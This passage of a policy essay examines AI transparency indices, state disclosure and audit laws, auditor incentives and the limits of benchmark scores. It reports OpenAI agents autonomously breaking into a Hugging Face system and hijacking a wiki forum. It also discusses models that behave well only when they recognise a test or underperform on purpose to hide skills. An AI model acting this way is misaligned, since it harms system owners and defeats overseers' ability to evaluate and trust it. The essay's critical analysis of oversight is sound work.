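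Companies published less about risk, perhaps because a bad result could help someone sue them. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI released risk-test results along with their models. Those four and Amazon named the outside parties they hired to assess risk, while Google, Meta and xAI were among those that did not. Seven companies disclosed the thresholds at which they would consider a risk too high. SB 53 now requires every large frontier developer to publish something on each of these subjects, so it should raise the minimum level of disclosure, at least for catastrophic risks. It won't do so for training data or usage, but the EU requires a summary of training content, which Wan and colleagues expect to raise scores.

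### Reading the fall from 58 to 41

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Changes in method account for a good part of both the rise and the fall, so only part of each can reflect a change in how much developers disclosed.

In 2023 the researchers used only public information. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, and companies used them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which explains much of the rise. In 2025 the researchers changed most of the 100 indicators. Only nine carried over intact, 55 were new, and several others became stricter. Earlier editions gave credit for descriptions of a model's capabilities as vague as "text generation".

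The set of companies also changed. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which lowered the mean, and the 2024 leader, which had scored 85, was no longer in the index. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only 5 or 6 points, because large gains at IBM and Writer partly offset losses at the other seven.

Disclosures that companies stopped making are better evidence of reduced openness than the average scores, because they don't depend on how the scoring may have changed. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs had said that it trained its earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and then stopped giving a figure. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of harmful content the company had considered, but Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

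Participation also affects the scores. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Part of the gap probably reflects real differences in openness, but writing a report also helps directly, because a company can include facts it has published nowhere else. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as whether anyone can download the weights, and found a much narrower gap, 4.6 points against 3.5. Google wrote its own report and Anthropic only responded to one, so Anthropic's 46 probably understates its openness a little compared with Google's 41.

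### What a high score does not establish

The researchers gave points for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice was safe. Indicator 58 concerns the risk thresholds that would delay a release, and a company can earn the point by stating that it has none. Indicator 54 covers risk-test results from before and after a developer adds its safeguards. IBM supplied no such comparison, explaining that the earlier version of the model was unsuitable for those tests, and the researchers accepted the explanation. Both rules make sense for measuring openness, since a buyer learns something useful when a company admits that it doesn't do something. But a company with careless practices could score very well by describing them in full.

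The researchers also did not check the answers against companies' internal records. A false statement could earn a point if it was specific enough, even though a true statement that was too vague would not. For the argument for disclosure in the first section, the index therefore provides evidence about whether information reaches the public and some evidence about whether it is complete, but little about whether it is true.

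The index is a performance metric, and companies can tailor their disclosures to score well on it. The researchers gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator, and IBM followed the format of the examples in almost all its answers. IBM then advertised its result in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, which calls transparency a guiding principle "from the outset". None of this is improper. The researchers want companies to compete on disclosure, and IBM released information on six indicators for which no other company did. Still, O'Neill's complaint that indicators are only surrogates for real objectives applies to the index as well as to school exams.

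Some supporters of open AI development rejected the index from the start. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023) criticised the first edition, and Nathan Lambert wrote in his introduction to the critique that the index defined transparency in a way that suited technology companies. He sees transparency as "openness in good faith". The later edition addresses some of this concern by asking for more specific information, but a checklist can't measure good faith. That edition also gives the release of weights only one point in a hundred, which anyone who wants to study a model directly will find far too little.

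Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, was also the California report's first author and helped write the EU's Code of Practice, so he has a stake in the case for transparency. But the centre publishes its reasons for each score, so anyone who suspects bias can check them.

### Effects after release

The 2025 edition was still the newest on the transparency index's website in July 2026. Two later reviews reached broadly similar conclusions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, which includes fairness and privacy. The other review covers what happens once people start using a model, a subject on which the transparency index found some of the largest gaps.

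Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assesses 13 developers, including Microsoft, using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose founders include several of the companies it assessed. The report covers four practices: sharing information about usage, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. The assessors divided these into 19 smaller activities (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

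The leading companies had made significant progress on usage information since 2025 and moderate progress on the other three areas. Companies that host their own models can study why people use them without exposing individual conversations, and some have published the results. Incident reporting was the weakest area, and companies outside the leading group had made only limited progress on it. Developers report child sexual abuse material that people generate or upload, but the public still does not know how often other kinds of misuse, serious incidents, and harms in general occur.

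Partnership on AI also noted that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly direct information to private recipients, as SB 53 does with incident reports. These disclosures do not fill the gaps in the public record.

### When the news is bad

In 2026 OpenAI began publishing failures of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running code or using websites. This takes more candour than publishing a benchmark score, because disclosing failures gives customers a reason to leave. The transparency index had no indicator for such cases. It has one for security incidents, in which outsiders threaten the model, and one for misuse, in which people use the model to do harm, but neither covers an agent that breaks into someone else's computer without being instructed to.

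According to *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026), an OpenAI agent acting autonomously hacked a system belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and this breach first brought the problem to wide notice. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) noted on 5 September that OpenAI had not disclosed that incident.

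Eleven days later, OpenAI published six more cases and announced a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes these as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed four more cases in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

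These ten cases add to public knowledge, but when an agent has entered someone else's system, a public list is a poor substitute for promptly telling the owner. SB 53's confidential incident reports go to a state office, not to the owner, so lawmakers could require developers to notify the owner directly.

### Whether candour pays

Customers give companies a reason to disclose only if they notice silence and hold it against the company. If they assumed the worst about any company that published nothing, every company with a better record than the worst would benefit from publishing it, and eventually only the worst would stay silent. Business buyers apparently do penalize silence to some extent, which would explain the high scores at the top of the index. Consumers seem not to, and Midjourney and Mistral disclosed nothing on any of the 34 indicators about inputs.

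OpenAI's experience with disclosure is mixed. Its September reports led to headlines such as *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026), which a competitor with the same incidents and no reports would have avoided. But when Reuters exposed the wiki incident, OpenAI's earlier silence became part of the story. The exposure may have prompted the new framework, although OpenAI could already have been preparing it. Press coverage alone doesn't show whether customers or regulators treated the company better for its openness.

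When disclosure is voluntary, a count of published incidents can make a careful company look more dangerous than a careless one. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents in a year. The first monitors its agents closely, finds 15 incidents and publishes them all. The second hardly monitors its agents, finds five and publishes none. The public records would then show 15 incidents at the first company and none at the second.

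A legal duty to publish would remove part of this distortion. The second company would have to report its five incidents, so the first would no longer be the only one in the headlines. A deadline would also stop either company from delaying publication until a convenient time. But the careful company would still report 15 incidents to the other's five and look three times worse, because companies can't report incidents they haven't found. A duty that applies only to known incidents could also discourage companies from looking for them.

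Lawmakers could require a minimum level of monitoring and have companies publish how much their agents were used and how they searched for problems. Readers could then distinguish a company that has few incidents from one that rarely checks for them. Without this information, a long list of published failures is weak evidence that a company is unsafe, and an empty list is even weaker evidence that it is safe.

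## How disclosures are checked

What developers publish under these laws starts as their own account of their conduct. Anyone can read what a company promises in its frontier AI framework, but few outsiders can see whether its staff ran the promised tests or what happened when a model did badly on one. The case for disclosure depends on these accounts being true and distinguishing careful developers from careless ones, and both require someone who can check them.

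### How much a claim is worth

A company's claim that it follows its framework is evidence only if compliant companies are more likely to make it than non-compliant ones. When the claim takes no effort and carries no risk, almost every company makes it, and people learn little from it.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how little. The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a reader is 60% confident that a developer follows its framework. Suppose also that 95% of compliant developers would claim to comply, and that 80% of non-compliant ones would claim it too. Once the developer makes the claim, the reader's confidence should be:

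(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80) = 0.57 / 0.89 ≈ 64%

The claim raises the probability that the developer is compliant by four percentage points. Suppose the developer also passes an audit that 90% of compliant developers and 20% of non-compliant ones would pass. The same calculation then gives a probability of 0.54 / 0.62, or about 87%.

| Evidence (illustrative) | Compliant developers | Non-compliant developers | Reader's confidence, starting from 60% |
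|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to comply | 95% | 80% | 64% |
| Passes the audit | 90% | 20% | 87% |
| Fails the audit | 10% | 80% | 16% |

The result depends on the ratio of the two groups' rates, which is about 1.2 for making the claim and 4.5 for passing the audit. If every developer passed the audit, the ratio would be 1 and the reader's estimate would stay at 60%, however thorough the audit looked.

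### False statements and penalties

California's SB 53, according to the text in AGORA, bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. The ban isn't limited to the documents that the act requires, so it appears to cover blog posts and interviews too. Because it covers misleading statements as well as false ones, a developer that announced nine good test results but left out a disastrous tenth might break the law even if everything it wrote was true.

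The act excuses a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model can't help anyone make a pathogen, and a user later proves otherwise. The act would probably excuse the company if it had tested the model competently, but not if it had sincerely relied on one hasty test. Without an exception like this, companies would have good reason to publish as little as they could. But the exception also means that a dispute may depend on what the company knew at the time, and most of the evidence for that is in the company's own files.

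Penalties depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek them, and only from large developers, so the act sets no fine for smaller frontier developers that lie about catastrophic risk, though it forbids them to do so. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

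Even a modest penalty for false claims could make claims of compliance more informative. If the threat of a lawsuit cut the share of non-compliant developers claiming compliance from 80% to 50%, the claim in the example would raise the reader's confidence that the developer complies from 60% to 74%. The threat would have this effect only if developers expected to be caught.

Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI's framework, published in May, commits the company to assessing each new model in four categories and giving it a risk tier from one to three in each. The system cards for its next three major releases contained no such tiers. OpenAI had assessed the two full releases among them under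 an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and had given one, GPT-6 Astra, the highest rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project objected that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, one of the four categories in the newer framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Whoever is right about the law, the Midas Project could make its case from public documents alone, because OpenAI had promised something specific and anyone could see that it was missing. The same method could not have shown whether a company had reported a risk tier honestly.

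### Employees who speak up

The people who worked on a risk tier are best placed to know if it is dishonest. SB 53 bars a developer from preventing a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, and from punishing one who does. The employee is protected even if the report turns out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe it.

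SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside the safety team who found a falsified test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

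Employees who do qualify get substantial help in court. An employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have punished the employee even without the report. If the employee wins, the court can also make the company pay the employee's legal fees. Illinois adopted the ban on retaliation, but its act doesn't include these rules on proof and legal fees.

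Both states also require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except that a report accusing an officer or director does not go to that person.

SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's own superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate. Journalists are not on the list. Neither are outside evaluators, the specialists developers invite to test their models, and their omission could matter a good deal.

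Suppose a safety researcher tells an outside evaluator that a test went worse than the system card suggests. The company fires her for mishandling confidential information, and she says it is punishing her for raising a safety problem.

The two accounts can't settle the matter, because each side would probably give its account whether or not it was true. The company's records would be much stronger evidence if someone neither side employs could examine them.

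Even if the researcher is right about the reason, SB 53's own protection might not apply, because the evaluator is neither a public authority nor part of the company. A developer has legitimate reasons to control what its staff send to outsiders, who may not be able to keep a dangerous finding secure. But evaluators learn a great deal from frank conversations with staff. If staff come to think they could lose their jobs over such conversations, evaluators will learn less, and their conclusions will deserve less weight.

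### What the state can check

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it, and may review those from the public. SB 53 doesn't give the office the power to inspect a company, question its staff or demand the test data behind a summary. The office can therefore notice that a report is late or doesn't make sense, but it would probably miss a plausible false report.

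The Attorney General has stronger tools. In August 2026 Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and in late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, an order to hand over evidence (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued OpenAI in mid-November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The alleged deception concerned the company's safety claims (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026)). No court has yet tested these allegations. The investigation also began only after the breach was known across the industry, so it is weak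 evidence that the state would discover a less publicized failure.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that without strong outside verification the state risks enforcing the law only against glaring violations. It notes that the California report behind SB 53 warned that "Transparency alone is insufficient", citing tobacco companies that distorted public understanding of smoking.

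Supporters of the law see it as a first step. In *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they explain that the law relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to verify what the companies disclose. The report's main argument is that rules written too early may entrench bad policy and rules written too late may leave people exposed, so a law that produces evidence about the risks is useful in the meantime.

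The defence of disclosure as a source of information for lawmakers is reasonable, but it doesn't show that verification already works. The Carnegie report concedes that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that government learns enough about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed companies' frameworks should be, because vague frameworks will leave verifiers little to check.

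Scott Singer, the lead writer of the Carnegie report, also co-wrote the California report that first proposed "trust but verify". By the time the Carnegie report came out, another of its writers had moved to the Office of Emergency Services, a third to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Few people understand frontier AI well enough to check it, and developers want to hire the same people.

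### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an outside examination. Its act, in the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, sets these rules:

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Large frontier developers, on the same definition as California's |
| When | Every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies, if that is later |
| Competence | The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety |
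| Independence | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result |
| Access | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents |
| Publication | Within 30 days, a summary and a redacted copy of the report on the developer's website |
| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

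The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviation, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge of compliance have real authority. It must set out the auditor's methods, the kinds of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The section on methods may be the most useful part for an outsider, who could use it to judge whether the auditor spent weeks on interviews and file checks or only a few hours on a company presentation.

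Developers keep some control over the process. They may forbid auditors from copying documents or taking notes, and require them to read everything on the premises. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for an auditor to reconstruct the evidence if someone later challenges the findings. The developer redacts the report before publishing it, and two state offices also receive redacted copies.

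The audit covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal use and the ban on false statements. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different part of the act, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. An auditor would still examine the company's procedures for identifying incidents, because the framework has to describe them.

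According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, even the best current outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. The paper also recommends examining the whole organisation, not just one system. The Illinois rules go some way towards both. The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance, from a time-limited look at one system to continuous verification that would hold up even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. A yearly audit under rules that the developer partly sets is far below the highest level.

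### Compliance and safety

A developer can pass the Illinois audit and still release a dangerous model. The auditor compares what the developer did with what the act and the developer's own framework require. If the framework sets a lenient threshold and the developer kept to it, the auditor should report compliance. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) also notes that the audit doesn't evaluate a model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards.

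The wording of a framework therefore matters as much as the skill of the auditor. No auditor can meaningfully check a promise like "we may also solicit external expert input", which NYU Stern quotes, because a company keeps it whether or not it ever consults an expert. An auditor could easily check a promise to have two outside teams test every model for 100 hours, but a company could also easily break it. So companies that expect an audit have a reason to promise less or use vaguer terms. Vague frameworks would let the careless developers in the earlier example comply on paper, and passing an audit would no longer distinguish them from careful ones.

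Publishing the frameworks is a partial remedy, because experts can compare them and say which are weak, and a company that weakened its promises just before its first audit would have to publish the change with a justification. NYU Stern would go further by having states set substantive standards for an adequate framework. An audit against such standards would come closer to assessing safety, but the state would have to settle questions about testing on which experts still disagree.

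### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the client chooses and pays them. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to submit yearly environmental audits and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 as they were. Under the reformed system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

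Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report a reading over the limit as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, which suggests that the incentives caused more of the misreporting than the individual auditors' character did. Plants under the reformed system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

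If 59% of plants broke the limit under the old system and auditors reported violations at only 7%, at least 88% of the violators got a clean report. A clean report from an equally lenient AI audit would raise the confidence of the reader in the earlier example from 60% to 63% at most, slightly less than the developer's own claim did.

The comparison with AI has limits. The technicians in Gujarat could repeat a measurement with an instrument, whereas much of an AI audit is a judgement about documents and procedures. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. On the other hand, AI auditors may be under more pressure than pollution auditors were, because there are only a few large developers and an auditor that lost one would lose a large share of the market.

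Illinois has dealt with only part of this problem. Its ban on payment by results means that a critical auditor still gets this year's fee, but the developer chooses the auditor and can hire a friendlier one next year. The act also doesn't define "financial interest" and has nothing like Gujarat's repeat measurements. Large developers already have to pay a state agency their share of the cost of running the law. The state could adopt more of the Gujarat design by having that agency collect audit fees, assign auditors at random and have a second team re-examine a sample of their work.

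Evaluators can depend on developers for resources as well as fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI to run AI models when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. The investigators used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, and the work may have been impossible without the credits. But an evaluator that needs free credits from the company it is investigating can't investigate a company that refuses to provide them.

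### Who will do the auditing

New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement much like Illinois's, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill. Technology trade groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that an audit mandate was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards.

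NYU Stern calls the industry argument about a shortage of auditors weak, because the audits don't begin until 2028 and a legal duty will create demand for auditors. It may well do so, but the shortage is real. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on compliance, warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that the act requires. The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but most of those standards have yet to be written for frontier AI. The first few audits will probably be uneven, so readers will have reason to study the methods section, but that isn't a strong argument against having audits.

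California is trying to establish a profession of AI auditors before requiring anyone to use it. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing (Johnson, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop standards for "independent verification organisations" and start certifying them by January 2028. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and bars anyone outside it from offering or conducting an AI audit (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, 2026). Neither law requires frontier developers to commission an audit. Virginia's HB 797 goes less far, telling a legislative commission to study how the state might license such auditors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on several of these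 measures, expects a bill in early 2027.

Registration will keep out some unqualified auditors and let the state remove bad ones. It won't change who hires them, and in Gujarat auditors who reported truthfully under one hiring arrangement distorted their findings under another.

A different proposal would put evaluators inside the companies. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether California should require this at the developers of the most powerful systems. On 7 December legislators introduced AB 1, which would add embedded evaluators to SB 53 and toughen its enforcement. Mowshowitz (2026), who strongly supports the bill, writes in *RTFB* that it follows the recommendations of the Newsom administration's recent report. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August, after its models hacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI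 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An evaluator who works at the company all year could see tests as they happen, and would be much harder to mislead than one who comes in once a year to read a file. But an evaluator who works alongside the company's staff every day may also come to share their views, so it would matter even more that someone other than the company pays the evaluator's salary.

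## What a performance score can and cannot show

An auditor can confirm that a developer kept its promises without learning whether its model works. To find that out, someone has to test the model or watch it in use, and count how often it gets things right. The performance argument assumes that the resulting number measures what matters, that the test resembles real use, and that nothing has inflated the result. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the developer reports its score accurately.

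### How a benchmark score is produced

A score depends on the choices of the people who ran the test as well as on the model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe their choices in unusual detail. Their benchmark, from Google, consists of questions that people find easy but AI models sometimes get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming.

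The researchers wrote questions in 23 categories, such as counting objects and sorting lists, and kept 321 that at least one of five leading models had failed at least once in four tries. They then wrote close variants of each, for example by renaming the people in it or changing the layout of a picture. They discarded questions that fewer than three out of four people could solve, and many others with ambiguous wording or a doubtful answer key. That left 136 "families" of four similar questions, or 544 questions.

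The researchers gave each model one question at a time, without web search or other tools, and collected six separate answers to each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro compared every answer with the key and marked it right or wrong. The headline score is the share of right answers across all questions and tries.

The meaning of a score depends on which tasks are chosen and how the answers are graded. The researchers left out easy questions that every model already answered reliably, so a model that scored 97% would presumably get fewer than 3% of all easy questions wrong. An automatic grader can also reject a correct answer because it is oddly worded. When the researchers had a model from another company, Anthropic, recheck the answers marked wrong, it flagged only about 3% of them as possibly right.

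Evaluators should always grade models by the same rules, but whether they should use the same prompts depends on the purpose, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. Identical prompts show how models compare under the same conditions, but finding out the most a model can do means looking for the prompt that suits it best. A developer could therefore publish two quite different but correct scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

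### What the number of questions can establish

Suppose a model answers 97% of 544 questions correctly, with one try at each. If the questions are a random sample from some larger set, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 544) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues report margins of about 1.5 points for models that score near 97%, after allowing for the similarity of the four questions in each family. The two best models scored 97.8% and 97.3% on this measure, a difference that could easily be luck. To halve the margin, the researchers would need about four times as many questions.

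*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried a more elaborate statistical model on 22 frontier AI models and three benchmarks, and in many cases this statistical model measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. But such estimates cover only chance variation in the choice of questions and in the model's answers, so they don't account for a wrong answer key, leaked questions or a test of the wrong skill.

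An average score is also a poor guide to rare failures, which matter most when a single mistake can kill someone. If a system fails at a rate p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with n trials without a failure, about 3/n at 95% confidence. A perfect score on 544 questions would be compatible with one failure in every 181 uses. To support a claim that the failure rate is under 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. A system that met this standard and was used a million times a day could still fail about 100 times a day.

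The trials also have to vary as real cases do. Testing a model on the same scan 30,000 times would show almost nothing about how well it would read the next patient's scan.

Small failure rates matter more when a task has many steps. If an AI agent has to complete 100 steps in a row and succeeds at each 99% of the time, it completes the whole task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete the whole task 99% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 99.99% of the time, a rate that takes 30,000 trials without a failure to support. This arithmetic assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs a mistake. An agent that checks and corrects its work could do much better.

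### Success once and success every time

People who rely on a system usually need it to work every time, which single-try accuracy doesn't measure. Kelly and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged only 86% on this stricter measure.

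| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and more than 29 points behind when every try has to succeed. On the most lenient measure, which requires only one right answer in 16, nearly all the models scored 99% or 100%. Because there were only 136 families, even a perfect score was uncertain, with a 95% interval that went down to 97.3%.

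On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. The second kind is a problem for anyone who tests a model before relying on it, because one correct answer doesn't show that the model will get the same question right again.

The strict score also depends on settings that readers may not think to ask about. Gemini 4 Carbon's score fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when it used less computation for reasoning. Almost all of that loss was in text, mathematics and spatial tasks, because extra reasoning hardly improves visual perception. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. The researchers counted refusals to answer as failures because the questions are harmless. If they had counted them as correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%. Their choice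 seems fair, but a reader who wanted to know only how often the model gives a wrong answer would prefer the higher figure.

A single person answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, so the best models did better than a typical person on a single try. This comparison is rough because the researchers had already removed the questions people found hardest and had people answer only one of the four in each family. Nobody measured whether the same person would get all 16 answers right, so 86% is not necessarily worse than human consistency.

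Models fail at different tasks from people. Across categories, the accuracy of people and models was negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest categories. This makes it difficult to calibrate trust in a model. Someone who watches a model solve a hard logic puzzle might reasonably assume that it can count the keys on a ring, because anyone she knows who could solve the puzzle could also count the keys.

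### Whether the test measures what matters

Even a reliable score is useless if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 scans at a hospital show a tumour. A program that labels every scan healthy would be 99% accurate and miss all ten tumours. The hospital would notice this if the vendor also reported the program's sensitivity, which would be zero.

Choosing a measure is harder for something abstract, such as reasoning or safety. A benchmark has construct validity to the degree that it measures what it is said to measure. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It consists of school word problems, and an answer is correct only if it matches the key exactly. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve similar problems. It is evidence of mathematical reasoning in general only to the extent that the problems represent everything else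 people mean by that phrase.

In Bean and colleagues' review, 29 experts found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity. The reviewers also noticed that some designers reuse readily available questions. If a benchmark takes questions from a school competition that forbids calculators, the numbers will be easy to work with, so a model's score won't predict how well it handles more difficult numbers.

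The review covers academic papers from 2018 to 2024, so the private tests that developers now run could be better or worse. A paper that gives no evidence that its test is valid may still describe a valid one, but readers would have to check that themselves, which few members of the public could do.

Automatic grading can lead designers to choose the wrong measure, because they are tempted to test whatever a machine can easily mark. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site, visitors instead put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such votes measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users, not how well a model performs in long and consequential work. For example, voters could choose an answer that gives the wrong drug dose because it sounds confident.

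### Whether the test resembles real use

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. Others used exam questions, mock websites or invented puzzles, which are cheaper to run and easier to mark. The international network advises evaluators to match the prompts, interaction style and difficulty to actual use as far as practical.

*Humanity's First Exam* deliberately tested the model by itself, giving it no tools and asking for a single reply. The same model might do better at arithmetic in a commercial chatbot with a calculator than it did in the exam, and worse as an agent that has to carry out a long series of actions. A buyer would have to test the finished product to predict either result.

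Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. This probably matters least for simple tests of skill, since a model that can't count the mugs in a picture still can't when it knows it is being tested. It matters more for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions. A model could behave well during the test and badly afterwards, or it could hide a dangerous skill by answering badly on purpose. More realistic tests reduce the problem, but evaluators can't be certain that a model hasn't recognised the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) lists test awareness, contamination and gaming among the matters that an evaluation report should address.

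### How scores become inflated

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. The model may then repeat a memorised answer, in which case its score is poor evidence of how it would handle a new question.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a direct way to detect this. The researchers gave four publicly available models a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep generating text after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, although none of them was in the prompt. It also reproduced the typo "examble" from the original. By this method it leaked 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with their reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, another Chinese model, leaked 9%.

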